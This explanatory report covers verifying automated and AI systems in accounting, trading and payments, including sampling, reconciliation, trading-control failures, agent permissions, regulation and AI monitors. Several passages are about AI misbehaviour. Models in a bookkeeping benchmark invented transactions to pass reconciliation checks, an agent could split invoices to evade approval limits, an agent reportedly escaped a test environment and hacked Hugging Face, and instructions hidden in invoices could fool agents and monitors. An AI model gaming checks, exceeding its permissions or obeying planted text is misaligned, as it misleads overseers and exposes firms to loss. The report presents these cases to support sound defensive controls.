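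Targeted sampling gives weaker evidence about ordinary entries. If the 100 ordinary entries the firm checks are all correct, the upper bound on the error rate among the 98,000 is about 3%, compared with roughly 1% for a purely random sample of 300. The firm may also have guessed wrong about where the errors are. If all 100 errors were among the ordinary entries, this sample would miss every one about 90% of the time, which is worse than a random sample would do. Fraudsters can also exploit a predictable selection, for example by sending invoices for $9,900 if the firm checks every invoice above $10,000.

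Error rates from a weighted sample need to be calculated separately for each group. Suppose the reviewer finds six errors among the 200 unusual entries and none among the 100 ordinary ones. This suggests an error rate of 3% in the unusual group, or 60 errors among its 2,000 entries, and gives no sign of errors elsewhere. Combining the groups would give a rate of six in 300, or 2%, and wrongly suggest 2,000 errors in the ledger.

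Auditors often use monetary unit sampling, which selects dollars instead of entries. Suppose the 100,000 entries add up to $300 million. An auditor who wants 300 items picks one dollar in every million and checks the entry it belongs to. Every entry of $1 million or more is certain to be picked, and a $30,000 entry is ten times as likely to be picked as a $3,000 one. If she finds no errors, then by the rule of three the largest plausible overstatement is about $3 million, or 1% of the total.

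This method is good at finding amounts that are too high but poor at finding ones that are too low, because an entry's chance of being selected depends on its recorded amount. If the software records a $90,000 invoice as $900, the auditor is unlikely to select it, and an invoice that the software never recorded can't be selected at all. To find missing invoices, the auditor has to start from outside the ledger, for example with delivery records or payments made after the end of the month.

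### A second figure or a second model

Reconciliation compares the system's result with a figure from another source. The ledger should show the same cash as the bank statement, after allowing for payments in transit, and the amount owed to a supplier should match the supplier's own statement. Sometimes the accountant can calculate the comparison figure herself. If a company owed an average of $40 million during the year at 5% interest, its interest cost should be about $2 million. If the ledger shows $1.7 million, she needs to find out why.

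A reconciliation covers every entry behind the total with little work, so it can expose a single large mistake that a sample would probably miss. But the two figures it compares must be independent. If the same software posts the entries, imports the bank statement and prepares the comparison, one fault can affect both figures.

A firm can also give the same cases to a second model and have people examine the disagreements. This helps less if the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose each is wrong on 2% of 100,000 entries. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on only about 40 entries. People would have about 3,900 disagreements to review, which would include nearly all of the first model's 2,000 errors. If the second model repeats half of the first one's errors, the comparison will miss 1,000 wrong entries because the models agree on them.

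In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that they share errors. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A second model of a different type, such as a simple scorecard beside a complex credit model, may therefore be a better check than another language model, even if it is less accurate. The firm should also sample some entries on which the models agree, because any errors they share will be among them.

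### When the truth comes late or never

In bookkeeping, a person can usually find the right answer in the original document, but no document shows whether a new borrower will repay. If a model predicts the risk of default within 12 months, the lender has to wait a year to check the predictions for today's loans, and by then it may have replaced the model.

Growth can make a lender's default rate misleading. Suppose that a lender has 10,000 loans from two years ago, of which 600 (6%) have defaulted, and 20,000 new ones, of which 200 (1%) have defaulted. Its overall default rate is 800 out of 30,000, or 2.7%, which is low because most of the loans have had little time to default. The lender has to compare the two groups at the same age. If 0.8% of the older loans had defaulted after six months, and 1% of the new ones have defaulted after the same time, the new loans are performing worse. Missed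 payments in the first few months also give a warning, though some borrowers who miss one later catch up.

A lender doesn't find out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. If the updated model in the nurse's case refused every agency worker, the lender would have no loans to agency workers from which it could discover the mistake, and its default figures could look excellent. Retraining would not help, because the new model's training data would include only people the old one had approved.

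Lenders have three partial remedies, none of them free of problems:

- They can assume that refused applicants would have behaved like approved ones with similar scores. This assumes that the score is right, which is what the lender wants to test.
- They can look in credit files to see whether refused applicants repaid a loan from someone else. But the other loan may have had a different price or size, and people who found another lender may differ from those who did not.
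- They can approve a small random group of applicants just below the cut-off and see what happens.

The last remedy gives the best evidence. Suppose a lender approves 200 such applicants for £1,000 each, and 40 default. If it loses 80% of each bad loan, the test costs £32,000, less the interest from those who repay. The lender learns that about 20% of this group default, with a plausible range of roughly 15% to 26%, but it learns nothing about applicants far below the cut-off. Defaulting may also damage a borrower's credit record, so a responsible lender would keep the loans small and exclude anyone who clearly could not afford the payments.

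### Why balanced books can be wrong

Double-entry bookkeeping seems to have a built-in test of accuracy. Every transaction affects at least two accounts by equal and opposite amounts, so the ledger must add up to zero. Software rarely fails this test, because most accounting programs reject entries that do not balance.

Suppose that a company pays $12,000 on 1 December for a year's insurance. By 31 December it has used one month of cover, so $1,000 is a cost and the remaining $11,000 is an asset. The software records the whole payment as a cost:

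| Account | Correct entry | Software's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | −$12,000 | −$12,000 |
| Prepaid insurance | +$11,000 | $0 |
| Insurance cost | +$1,000 | +$12,000 |
| Total | $0 | $0 |

Both versions balance, and the cash in both matches the bank statement. But the software's version understates December's profit by $11,000 and overstates profit by $1,000 in each of the next 11 months. The books would also balance if the software left out an invoice, entered one twice or recorded a sale in the wrong month. To find the insurance error, somebody has to read the policy or notice that December's insurance cost is 12 times what it should be.

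### AI in the monthly close

Each month, accountants "close" the books by recording missing items, spreading costs over the right periods, reconciling the balances and producing the accounts. In *Human + AI in Accounting* (2025), Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie studied how AI changes this work. They surveyed 277 accountants and analysed data from 79 small and mid-sized firms that used AI accounting software.

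Accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week and moved about 8.5% of their time from routine data entry to tasks such as talking to clients and checking quality. Firms closed their monthly books 7.5 days sooner, and their ledgers contained 12% more detail. Experienced accountants tended to step in where the software reported low confidence.

These results are encouraging about speed but are weaker evidence about accuracy, because a more detailed ledger is more useful only if the details are right. Accountants who take up new tools may also have been more efficient to begin with. The people in the study worked alongside the software, so the study does not show how well the software would do on its own.

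Penrose, which develops AI accounting software, tested language models on bookkeeping in *AccountingBench* (2025). It gave them a year of records from a real software business, had them close the books month by month, and compared their balances with those of a professional accountant. Some models gave up before completing a month. The best stayed within about 5% of the accountant's figures for the first few months but were off by more than 15% by the end of the year.

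Errors grew because each month starts from the previous month's balances. If a model records $5,000 of repairs as equipment every month, the first month's accounts look almost right, but after a year the accounts overstate equipment by $60,000, before depreciation. A model that uses earlier entries as a guide may also repeat its first mistake as if it were the company's normal practice.

The models in Penrose's test had to reconcile their accounts before moving on, and they often passed this check even though their books were wrong. When the totals did not match, some invented transactions or brought in unrelated ones to make up the difference. A human bookkeeper under pressure might do the same, and the remedy for both is to separate the job of making entries from the job of reconciling them and to require a source document for every entry. The company should also have a person confirm the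 closing balances before the next month begins, so that errors do not carry forward unnoticed.

Penrose's percentages are poor evidence of current performance. Penrose sells software in this field and tested only one company's books, and AI developers have since released much stronger models. *Finch* (2025), a test by other researchers, used spreadsheets and emails from the energy company Enron and other businesses. GPT-5.1 Pro completed fewer than 40% of the test's 172 finance and accounting assignments. That model is no longer the strongest either, and the assignments did not include a year of consecutive closes. A company can test a current system by having it repeat last year's close in a copy of the ledger and comparing the result with the accounts the auditors approved.

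### What managers and auditors have to show

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes executives certify the accounts personally. Section 404 of the Act also requires the management of a company listed in the United States to assess its internal control over financial reporting every year. The outside auditor must give an opinion on those controls too, though many smaller and newly listed companies are exempt from this requirement.

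Management has to report any material weakness, meaning a flaw that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material error in the accounts will go undetected. If nobody tests the software that assigns a company's invoices, management may have to report a material weakness even if every entry turns out to be right.

An error is material if it could influence a reasonable investor. Auditors often start from about 5% of pre-tax profit, so for a company that earns $20 million, errors of $1 million could be material. The clean sample of 300 items described above could still miss an overstatement of up to $3 million, which is too much. To lower that limit to $1 million by sampling alone, the auditor would need 900 items. She can check fewer if tests of the company's controls and comparisons with outside figures also support the accounts.

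Management must judge its controls against a recognised framework. Most American companies use the one from COSO, a group of five accounting and finance associations, which last revised it in 2013. In *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026), COSO applies its existing framework to the new technology instead of writing a separate one. For AI bookkeeping, the evidence would include:

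- who approved each version of the model and its prompts, and on what test results;
- which entries the software can post without a person's approval;
- how staff chose their samples and what they found, including when they found nothing;
- who prepared each reconciliation and how they explained the differences;
- what the company did about similar entries after it found an error.

Under standards from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the American audit regulator, an auditor may rely on a fully automated control without repeating earlier tests of it. She must first confirm that the control hasn't changed and find that the company controls access and program changes well. This makes sense for a rule such as "block any invoice that exceeds the purchase order", but little sense for a language model that can answer the same question differently tomorrow or that a supplier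 can replace without notice.

The PCAOB has updated its standards for auditors who use software to analyse electronic data, effective for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. Auditors can now search a whole ledger for unusual entries, but they must investigate what they find and assess whether the data they receive is reliable. The changes do not deal specifically with generative AI. In a 2024 staff paper, the PCAOB reported that audit firms were using generative AI mainly for research and administrative work, and that the firms' staff remained responsible for the results.

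In Britain, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) regulates auditors and publishes the UK Corporate Governance Code. Under the code, for financial years starting from January 2026, the boards of the companies it covers should declare whether their material controls, including those over reporting, were effective. A company may depart from the code if it explains why. Unlike section 404, the code does not require the auditor to give a separate opinion on the controls.

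The FRC's 2025 guidance on AI in audit gives an example of how auditors can use an AI tool and explains what they should document. In a review published at the same time, the FRC found that the six largest audit firms generally did not formally measure how automated tools affected audit quality, so they had little evidence about whether the tools worked.

### False references in a Deloitte report

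A written report has no total to reconcile, so it has to be checked differently. In July 2025, an Australian government department published a review of an IT system that automatically penalises jobseekers on welfare. The department had commissioned the review from Deloitte Australia for about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

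Deloitte issued a corrected version in October and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. In the new version, it disclosed that it had used a generative AI model for part of the work, but it did not say whether the AI had produced the false references. The department said the review's substance and recommendations had not changed. But invented sources give readers good reason to doubt the rest, especially in a review that a government bought to assure itself that a system was sound.

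Checking a small sample would probably have caught the problem. The original list had 141 references and the corrected one had 127. If the 14 that disappeared were all false, a reviewer who looked up 20 references at random would have found at least one of them about 90% of the time. Looking up all 141 by hand, at five minutes each, would have taken less than 12 hours. Software can do much of the searching in library catalogues and court databases, but a person still has to read a real source to see whether it supports the claim.

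## How are trading systems and AI agents kept within limits?

When a system's actions are too fast or too numerous for people to approve each one, people decide in advance what the system may do, and software blocks everything else. A share order can reach the exchange in a fraction of a second, and an AI agent can send several hundred payments in a few minutes. Checking a sample afterwards may show what went wrong, but the money may already be gone.

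Trading firms have the longest experience with such limits. Two of their most expensive failures began with human mistakes rather than AI, but an AI agent could do as much damage through the same weaknesses.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the events in an October 2013 order.

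Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. Knight had updated the router for a new trading programme that began that morning. The new code reused a flag, a marker attached to an order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. Knight's procedures did not require a colleague to check the work.

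On the eighth server, the flag switched on Power Peg. Power Peg should have stopped once the small orders had filled the customer's order, but Knight had moved the counter that tracked this in 2005 and had not retested the function. The server kept sending orders, turning 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with unwanted purchases of about $3.5 billion and unwanted sales of about $3.15 billion, and lost more than $460 million.

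Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg and an error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Once trading began, engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which switched on Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up, but had not connected the limit to any software that could stop orders. The positions grew to more than 3,000 times the limit. A cap on the size of each order would not have helped much, because the individual orders were small. Knight needed a cap on their total, or a program that compared the orders leaving the router with the orders that had entered it.

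### Citigroup's warnings and blocks

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell $58 million of shares. According to the penalty notices that the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority published in May 2024, the trader typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field, which created a basket of shares worth $444 billion.

Citigroup had two kinds of control on such an order. A hard block rejects the order, and the trader cannot override it. A soft block displays a warning that the trader can dismiss.

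| What happened to the basket | Value |
|---|---|
| The trader created it by mistake | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks rejected part of it | $255 billion |
| The rest went to a trading algorithm after the trader dismissed the warnings | $189 billion |
| The algorithm sold shares before the trader cancelled the order | $1.4 billion |

The warnings appeared in one pop-up window with 711 lines, and the trader could see 18 of them without scrolling. The software did not require the trader to read the rest. No hard block applied to the whole basket, so the bank's software rejected part of it and let the rest through.

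Citigroup's loss, about $48 million, would have been far larger if the algorithm had not been built to spread its sales over the day. The bank had staff monitoring trading in real time, but they were too slow to escalate alerts. Two regulators fined the bank a total of £61.6 million.

Turning every warning into a hard block would be impractical, because traders sometimes have good reasons to place unusually large orders. But mistakes of this kind are often so large that even a generous limit would stop them. If the desk rarely sold more than $200 million at once, a hard block at $500 million would hardly ever have interfered with its work, but it would have stopped the mistaken basket, which was almost 900 times that limit.

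### Limits that trading rules require

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5 in 2010, partly because some brokers were letting customers send orders straight to exchanges without any checks. A broker with market access must have controls that reject an order if it would take a customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital threshold. The controls must also reject orders that have an unreasonable price or size or look like duplicates. The broker generally has to control these checks itself, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

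The rule was already in force when Knight failed, and Knight became the first firm the SEC penalised under it, paying $12 million. A legal duty to set limits doesn't ensure that a firm connects them properly. The rule also leaves the level of each limit to the broker.

The EU's standards for algorithmic trading, which have applied since January 2018, name the controls in more detail. The last column applies them to the two cases:

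| Control | What it does | Where it could have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Blocks orders outside a set price range | Neither case began with a wrong price |
| Maximum order value and volume | Blocks orders that are too large | Citigroup, if applied to the whole basket |
| Message limit | Stops the firm sending too many orders to an exchange | Knight |
| Execution throttle | Disables a strategy after a set number of repetitions, until a designated person restarts it | Knight |
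| Kill function | Cancels unexecuted orders at any or all exchanges | Both, if staff had used it quickly |

The firm's monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. If a trader wants to send an order that a pre-trade control has blocked, risk management must verify it and a designated person must authorise it. Such exceptions are allowed only temporarily, for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. This approval process resembles the maker-checker rule, whereas Citigroup's pop-up let the person who made the mistake also approve it.

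### An agent that pays suppliers

A trading algorithm mostly sends and cancels orders. An AI agent can read emails, search databases, call other programs and choose the sequence of these steps. The company using it therefore has to limit which tools it can access as well as how much it can spend.

Suppose a wholesaler makes 2,000 supplier payments a week, 1,900 of them for £10,000 or less, and wants an agent to handle the routine ones. An invoice for £18,400 then arrives from a packaging company the wholesaler has used for years, but it gives a new bank account number.

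| Control | The wholesaler's setting | What happens to the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent has its own login | The log shows which steps the agent took |
| Least privilege | It can read invoices, orders and supplier records, and propose payments | It finds the order and confirms delivery |
| Prohibited actions | It cannot add suppliers or change bank details | It cannot save the new account number |
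| Value threshold | A person approves any payment above £10,000 | A clerk would have to approve it in any case |
| Dual authorisation | Two people approve payments above £100,000 and all changes of bank details | A clerk phones the supplier on its old number, and a supervisor reviews the change |
| Escalation | It must stop if two documents disagree | It sends the case to the clerk, and the payment waits |
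| Log | The system stores each step and each tool used | An auditor can see why the agent stopped |
| Shutdown | Two named managers can revoke the agent's login | Nobody needs to use it |

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) recommended most of these controls in its June consultation report. It suggested restricting agents' direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to carry out the transaction. The wholesaler restricts access only for larger payments, because doing so for all 2,000 would leave the agent little but paperwork.

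A separate login matters because, if the agent used the clerk's, the log would attribute the agent's payment proposals to her, and the wholesaler could not revoke the agent's access without locking her out. In its response to the FSB, the American bank JPMorgan Chase called for ways to distinguish an agent's actions from those of people and traditional software, which it treats as the basis for other preventive controls.

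Least privilege means giving the agent only the permissions its task requires. The FSB extends the principle to sub-agents, which handle parts of an agent's work. It also recommends permissions that change with the circumstances. For example, the wholesaler might let the agent open a supplier's file only while the agent has an invoice from that supplier to process. If the agent searches the payroll database, somebody should investigate, even if all its payments are correct.

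A company has to build the prohibitions into the payment system, not just the agent's instructions. A line in the prompt such as "never change bank details" is more like one of Citigroup's soft blocks, because the agent may misread it, or text hidden in an invoice may contradict it. If the agent's login lacks permission to change bank details, text in a prompt or invoice can't grant it. CNA reports that policymakers are increasingly worried about systems that get around safeguards, citing a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Companies therefore also have to test whether an agent can get around their restrictions.

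### Setting the thresholds

A limit on each payment does not limit the total. Suppose the wholesaler's agent malfunctions and sends one payment a second, each just under £10,000, and that a manager needs ten minutes to notice and stop it:

600 payments × £10,000 = about £6 million.

The wholesaler's small payments normally total about £320,000 a day. If the wholesaler also caps that total at £400,000, the payment system stops the agent after about 40 payments, even if no manager has noticed. Knight had no working cap of this kind.

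An agent might also get around a threshold without intending to deceive. Told to pay suppliers promptly, it could split an £18,400 invoice into two payments of £9,200 because neither payment would need approval. The wholesaler can prevent this by applying the threshold to the total paid to each supplier over, say, seven days.

Dual authorisation is weaker if both people look at the same screen and make the same assumption. In August 2020, Citibank was handling a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest, but sent nearly $900 million, almost all of it the bank's own money. The three people who approved the transaction had all misunderstood the same setting in the payment software. The wholesaler's clerk and supervisor would do better to check different things, such as the supplier's account number and the amount leaving the bank.

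The company also has to decide what happens when nobody answers an approval request. An agent that waits an hour for approval and then pays anyway has no real threshold. The safer default is to keep the payment blocked and send a reminder to a second person before the invoice is due.

### How the FSB changed its advice

When the FSB published its consultation report, it warned that the risks of autonomous AI could "materialise at great speed" and that agents might stray from a firm's intentions before staff noticed, according to Khaleej Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). The draft listed human approval for high-risk actions among many possible steps. The final version of 15 October is firmer. CNA reports that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and that the FSB calls more intensive oversight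 "critical" in higher-risk uses.

A trigger is a condition, set by the firm in advance, that requires the agent to ask a person, such as a payment above £10,000 or a bank account the firm has never paid. The firm can also tell the agent to ask when it is unsure, but an agent that is confidently wrong would not ask. Fixed triggers miss dangers the firm didn't foresee, so it makes sense to use both methods and to add a trigger whenever an incident reveals a new danger.

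The FSB also dropped its June suggestion that firms with growing numbers of agents adapt their human resources controls to treat the agents as "synthetic employees". It now wants firms to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans and may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways".

Like a new clerk, an agent needs an identity, a job description, limited permissions and a manager, and the firm should cancel its access when it no longer needs the agent. But managers trust clerks for reasons that don't apply to agents. A clerk who has handled invoices honestly for five years will probably do so tomorrow, and she knows that she could lose her job or go to prison if she doesn't. Those penalties don't deter an agent, and new instructions or tools can change its behaviour overnight. If the wholesaler runs 50 copies of the same agent, they may all make the same mistake on the same day,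 which 50 clerks rarely would.

### Singapore's guidelines and its runtime framework

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, has gone further on AI agents than most authorities. It issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation.

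The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* reports that firms should meet the expectations in sections 3 and 4 of the guidelines from 7 October 2027, and those in sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028. Digital Policy Alert describes sections 3 and 4 as covering oversight and risk management systems, and sections 5 and 6 as covering controls over the AI life cycle and the firm's capabilities.

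The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* explains how the guidelines work. A firm keeps an inventory of each AI system's approved uses and the people accountable for it. It then assesses the risk of each use, partly by how much autonomy it has given the system. Basic policies are enough for uses such as proofreading emails, while credit decisions and insurance underwriting need stricter controls. If a firm cannot reduce the risks of a supplier's AI to a level it accepts, it should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service.

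These guidelines contain little that is specific to agents, and MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance would help. In the meantime, firms can refer to Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a framework that MAS developed with financial institutions and technology companies and published on 3 July 2026. "Runtime" means while the system is operating. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* explains that the framework is needed because agents increasingly act faster than people can practically intervene.

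The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) describes three parts of the SAFR framework: what a firm authorises an agent to do, how the firm assesses each proposed action before the agent carries it out, and which records the firm keeps for review and for fixing problems. According to Fintech News Singapore, SAFR is meant for agents that act on their own, such as by initiating payments, submitting trading orders or approving credit applications. Under SAFR, a separate program would check each payment the wholesaler's agent proposes against the limits, then allow it, block it or send it to a clerk. Brokers' pre-trade controls handle share orders in much the same way.

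SAFR has less legal force than the guidelines. Baker McKenzie points out that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) describes it as developed by the industry. A Singaporean bank can therefore ignore SAFR, but from October 2028 it must show MAS that it adequately controls its agents in some other way.

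Singapore's IMDA, the government body responsible for the digital economy, has a separate framework for agents in all industries. IMDA warns that automation bias becomes a bigger concern as agents become more capable, and advises organisations to define the significant checkpoints at which people should be involved. People may review approval requests more carefully if the requests are fewer and better chosen.

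### AI that monitors AI

Limits on payments do not show whether the agent is working sensibly within them. The FSB's draft pointed out that an agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and can err at any of them, as The Asian Banker reports. Small error rates add up quickly. If each of 200 steps is right 99.9% of the time, and errors are independent, the chance that a whole task is free of errors is:

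0.999²⁰⁰ = 0.82

Almost one task in five would contain a mistake. At 1,000 tasks a day, people would have to read 200,000 steps a day. The FSB accepts that firms may sometimes need another AI agent to help monitor these steps.

A monitor reduces the work but does not remove it. Suppose that it catches 90% of the 200 wrong steps each day and raises a false alarm on 0.5% of the correct ones:

- Real errors it flags: 200 × 90% = 180
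- Correct steps it flags: 199,800 × 0.5% = 999
- Share of alerts that are real: 180 ÷ 1,179 = 15%

At three minutes each, the alerts would take people about 59 hours a day to review. Most would be false alarms, and reviewers who see mostly false alarms learn to click through warnings. The firm could group alerts by task or show reviewers only those where an error would be expensive.

The more serious objection is that the monitor may have the same blind spots as the agent. Language models tend to share errors, as the comparison of more than 350 of them found, and two models that read the same document can both be misled by it. Suppose an agent makes 100 harmful payments, of which 70 are ordinary mistakes and 30 result from instructions that fraudsters hid in invoices. A monitor that misses 10% of the ordinary mistakes but 80% of the planted ones would let 31 payments through:

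70 × 10% + 30 × 80% = 7 + 24 = 31

A test that used only ordinary mistakes would have led the firm to expect ten.

The firm can use a different type of model as the monitor and show it only the payee, account number and amount, so that it never sees hidden text in the invoice. The monitor would then miss mistakes that only the invoice could reveal. For some dangers, a fixed rule is better than either model. For example, a rule that blocks payments to any account number not in the supplier file would stop every planted instruction that redirects a payment to a new account.

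Firms should also let the monitor stop an action, but not approve one that requires human approval. Then if the monitor fails, the firm loses time to false alarms or goes without an extra check, but its other limits still apply. Firms also have to test the monitor with known errors from time to time, as they do with human reviewers, and the tests should include the kinds of deception that might fool both systems.

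### Industry's case and the cost of human checks

Large financial firms want freedom to choose among these controls. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA), which represents them through member associations in Europe, Asia and North America, supported most of the practices in the FSB's draft but asked the FSB to avoid language that could require human oversight in all circumstances (GFMA, 2026). It argued that for lower-risk and internal uses, automated controls, alerts, comparison with other models and independent testing may work as well as human oversight and be easier to sustain than manual reviews that add no value.

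The association is more broadly concerned that supervisors might turn examples into requirements. A global bank might then face different rules on the same agent in each country. AI suppliers often provide their own safety controls and logs, so a bank that uses several suppliers already has to build separate monitoring for each. A rule that prescribed one design could add to this work without making the agents safer.

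Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, made nearly the opposite criticism. It warned that firms have a commercial incentive to move fast, so a voluntary menu could validate whatever they were already doing. In its view, firms tend to follow such frameworks only as far as they are already willing to go.

Trading history gives each side some support. Knight left its ceiling unconnected despite a rule requiring controls, so a detailed requirement does not guarantee compliance. But the rule allowed the SEC to penalise the firm for weak controls, which a voluntary menu would not have done. A reasonable compromise is to require certain functions, such as a cap on total exposure and a way to stop the system, and let firms set the numbers and choose the technology. The EU's trading standards come close to this.

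Cost explains much of the industry's resistance to compulsory reviews. The McKinsey estimate quoted in The Business Times, that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a customer service agent at a bank, compares with 20% to 25% for tokens, the units in which AI suppliers charge for text. The bank would therefore save more by reviewing fewer cases than by finding a cheaper model. If each case cost £1, of which review accounted for 72p, reviewing one case in four instead of all of them would save:

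100 × 72p − 25 × 72p = £54 per 100 cases.

Dropping the 75 reviews is worthwhile only if they would have prevented no more than £54 of harm on average. The McKinsey figure measures what the reviews cost, not the harm they prevent. It also concerns a single agent, and the letter that quotes it does not explain how McKinsey arrived at it. The share would be quite different for the wholesaler, where people approve only 100 payments a week, which takes a little over eight hours at five minutes each. If the wholesaler lowered its threshold to £1,000 and this brought in 700 payments, the approvals would take 58 hours.

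According to the letter, another problem is harder to measure, which is that agents act much faster than people can currently change the policies and limits that govern them. The letter cites an executive at a global bank who said that how to adjust an agent's permissions on the spot was a difficult question that needed more study. A company can partly prepare by approving stricter limits in advance, such as a daily cap of £50,000 that the duty manager can switch to at once if suppliers report fake invoices.

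### What a kill switch cannot undo

Under the EU's trading standards, the kill function cancels unexecuted orders. Citigroup's trader cancelled the mistaken order, which stopped the sale of the remaining $187.6 billion of shares but did not reverse the sale of the first $1.4 billion. Knight likewise had to keep most of its unwanted trades and exit the resulting positions at a loss.

Payments can be just as final. In the EU, an instant payment in euros has to reach the recipient within ten seconds, which is less time than a manager needs to read an alert. A company can ask the receiving bank to return the money, but a fraudster will usually have moved it by then. Honest recipients may also refuse to return it. Some of Revlon's lenders kept about $500 million that Citibank had sent them by mistake, and a judge ruled in their favour in 2021. An appeals court reversed that ruling in 2022, more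 than two years after the payment.

A switch works better if the firm delays payments, because a delayed payment can still be stopped. The wholesaler could hold every payment to a new account for 24 hours and release ordinary payments twice a day instead of immediately. Few suppliers would notice, and a manager who discovered a problem at noon could still cancel the afternoon's payments. A bank cannot delay a payment for a customer waiting at a till, so it has to rely more on blocking bad payments before they are made.

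Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also create new errors. Suppose the wholesaler's agent has sent 60 of 100 payments but recorded only 50 in the ledger when a manager shuts it down. A clerk who relied on the ledger to finish the job would pay ten suppliers twice. The wholesaler can prevent this by giving every invoice a unique payment number that its bank accepts only once, and by having staff reconcile the ledger with the bank's records before they resume. Knight's engineers made their situation worse by changing the system before they understood the problem. Managers should therefore practise a shutdown and decide beforehand which state is safe to leave the system in.

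An AI agent can cause harm without making a payment. If it emails a customer's bank statements to the wrong person, revoking its login prevents further emails but doesn't undo the disclosure. An agent that can send confidential data outside the firm therefore needs a control that blocks the data before it is sent.

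## Where is human review most needed?

Blocks and spending limits stop actions that a firm can rule out beforehand. Most decisions, such as refusing a loan or rejecting an insurance claim, are harder to judge because nobody can tell whether they are mistakes without investigating, and reviewers have time to investigate only some of them.

### Six criteria

A firm can use six criteria to decide where its reviewers should spend their time:

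- **Size of harm:** what a wrong decision costs everyone it affects.
- **Reversibility:** whether the firm can undo the decision, and how quickly.
- **Rights and livelihood:** whether the decision affects someone's home, income, health cover or access to a bank account.
- **Novelty:** whether the case differs from those on which the firm built and tested the model.
- **Model uncertainty:** how unsure the model is.
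- **The reviewer's information:** whether the reviewer knows, or can find out, something the model does not.

The letter in The Business Times on the cost of human checks lists customer impact, value at risk, reversibility and uncertainty, which are close to four of these. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, use a simpler scheme. They rate the risk of each use of AI, then recommend human-on-the-loop oversight for low risks and human-in-the-loop oversight for medium and high ones. Yet they recommend on-the-loop oversight for financial fraud detection, because monitoring can reduce the risk without slowing payments. Fraud is not a low risk for a bank, so the level of risk cannot be the only factor that determines the form of oversight.

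Several of the six criteria favoured a review of the nurse's refused car loan. The refusal could affect her livelihood if she needs the car for work, and it was reversible only if somebody noticed the error. The case was also novel in one respect, because the supplier had updated the model three weeks earlier. She got a review, but it achieved nothing because the lending officer had no information beyond the model's score. The reviewer's information determines whether a review can correct an error, whereas the other criteria indicate where an error is likely or serious.

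The criteria often conflict:

- **Harm and speed.** A stolen payment may be gone for good, which is a reason to check it first, but the customer is waiting at the till. The bank can resolve this by blocking the payment and reviewing the block, since a block is easier to undo than a payment.
- **Money and livelihood.** A £50,000 error between two large companies costs more than a frozen account with £60 in it, but the owner of the frozen account may be unable to buy food.
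- **Novelty and information.** The model is least reliable on new kinds of cases, but the reviewer has no experience of them either. In FinTech Global's *AI is moving closer to the risk decision*, the head of a company that sells financial crime software says that fraudsters change their methods weekly. An analyst who has never seen a new trick can still phone the customer.

### When a review pays for itself

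A simple calculation combines several of the criteria. Let *p* be the probability that a decision is wrong, *L* the loss if it is wrong, *d* the share of errors a reviewer detects, and *c* the cost of a review.

Without a review, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With one, the firm still loses *p* × *L* × (1 − *d*) on average, because the reviewer misses some errors, and it also pays *c*. The review is worthwhile if it saves more than it costs:

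*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*

Suppose that reviewers detect 70% of errors and that each review costs $4:

| | $200 invoice | $50,000 payment |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an error | 1% | 0.2% |
| Expected loss without review | $2 | $100 |
| Expected loss that a review prevents | $1.40 | $70 |
| Cost of the review | $4 | $4 |
| Worth reviewing? | No | Yes |

The large payment is five times less likely to be wrong, but it is still much the better use of a reviewer's time.

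The same formula gives a threshold. At a 1% risk of error, a review pays for itself on invoices above about $570:

4 ÷ (0.01 × 0.70) = $571

This assumes that the company loses the whole amount. If suppliers usually return 80% of a mistaken payment, the loss is a fifth as large and the threshold rises to about $2,860. More reversible decisions therefore have a smaller *L*. The cost of a review should include the reviewer's pay, any delay, and the harm from reversing correct decisions.

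### What the calculation leaves out

A firm that counts only its own losses will review too little. Suppose that 3% of a lender's refusals are wrong, and that each wrong refusal costs the lender $150 in lost profit and the applicant $3,000, perhaps because she has to turn down a job she could only reach by car. With the same detection rate and cost as before:

- Loss to the lender that a review prevents: 0.03 × $150 × 0.70 = $3.15
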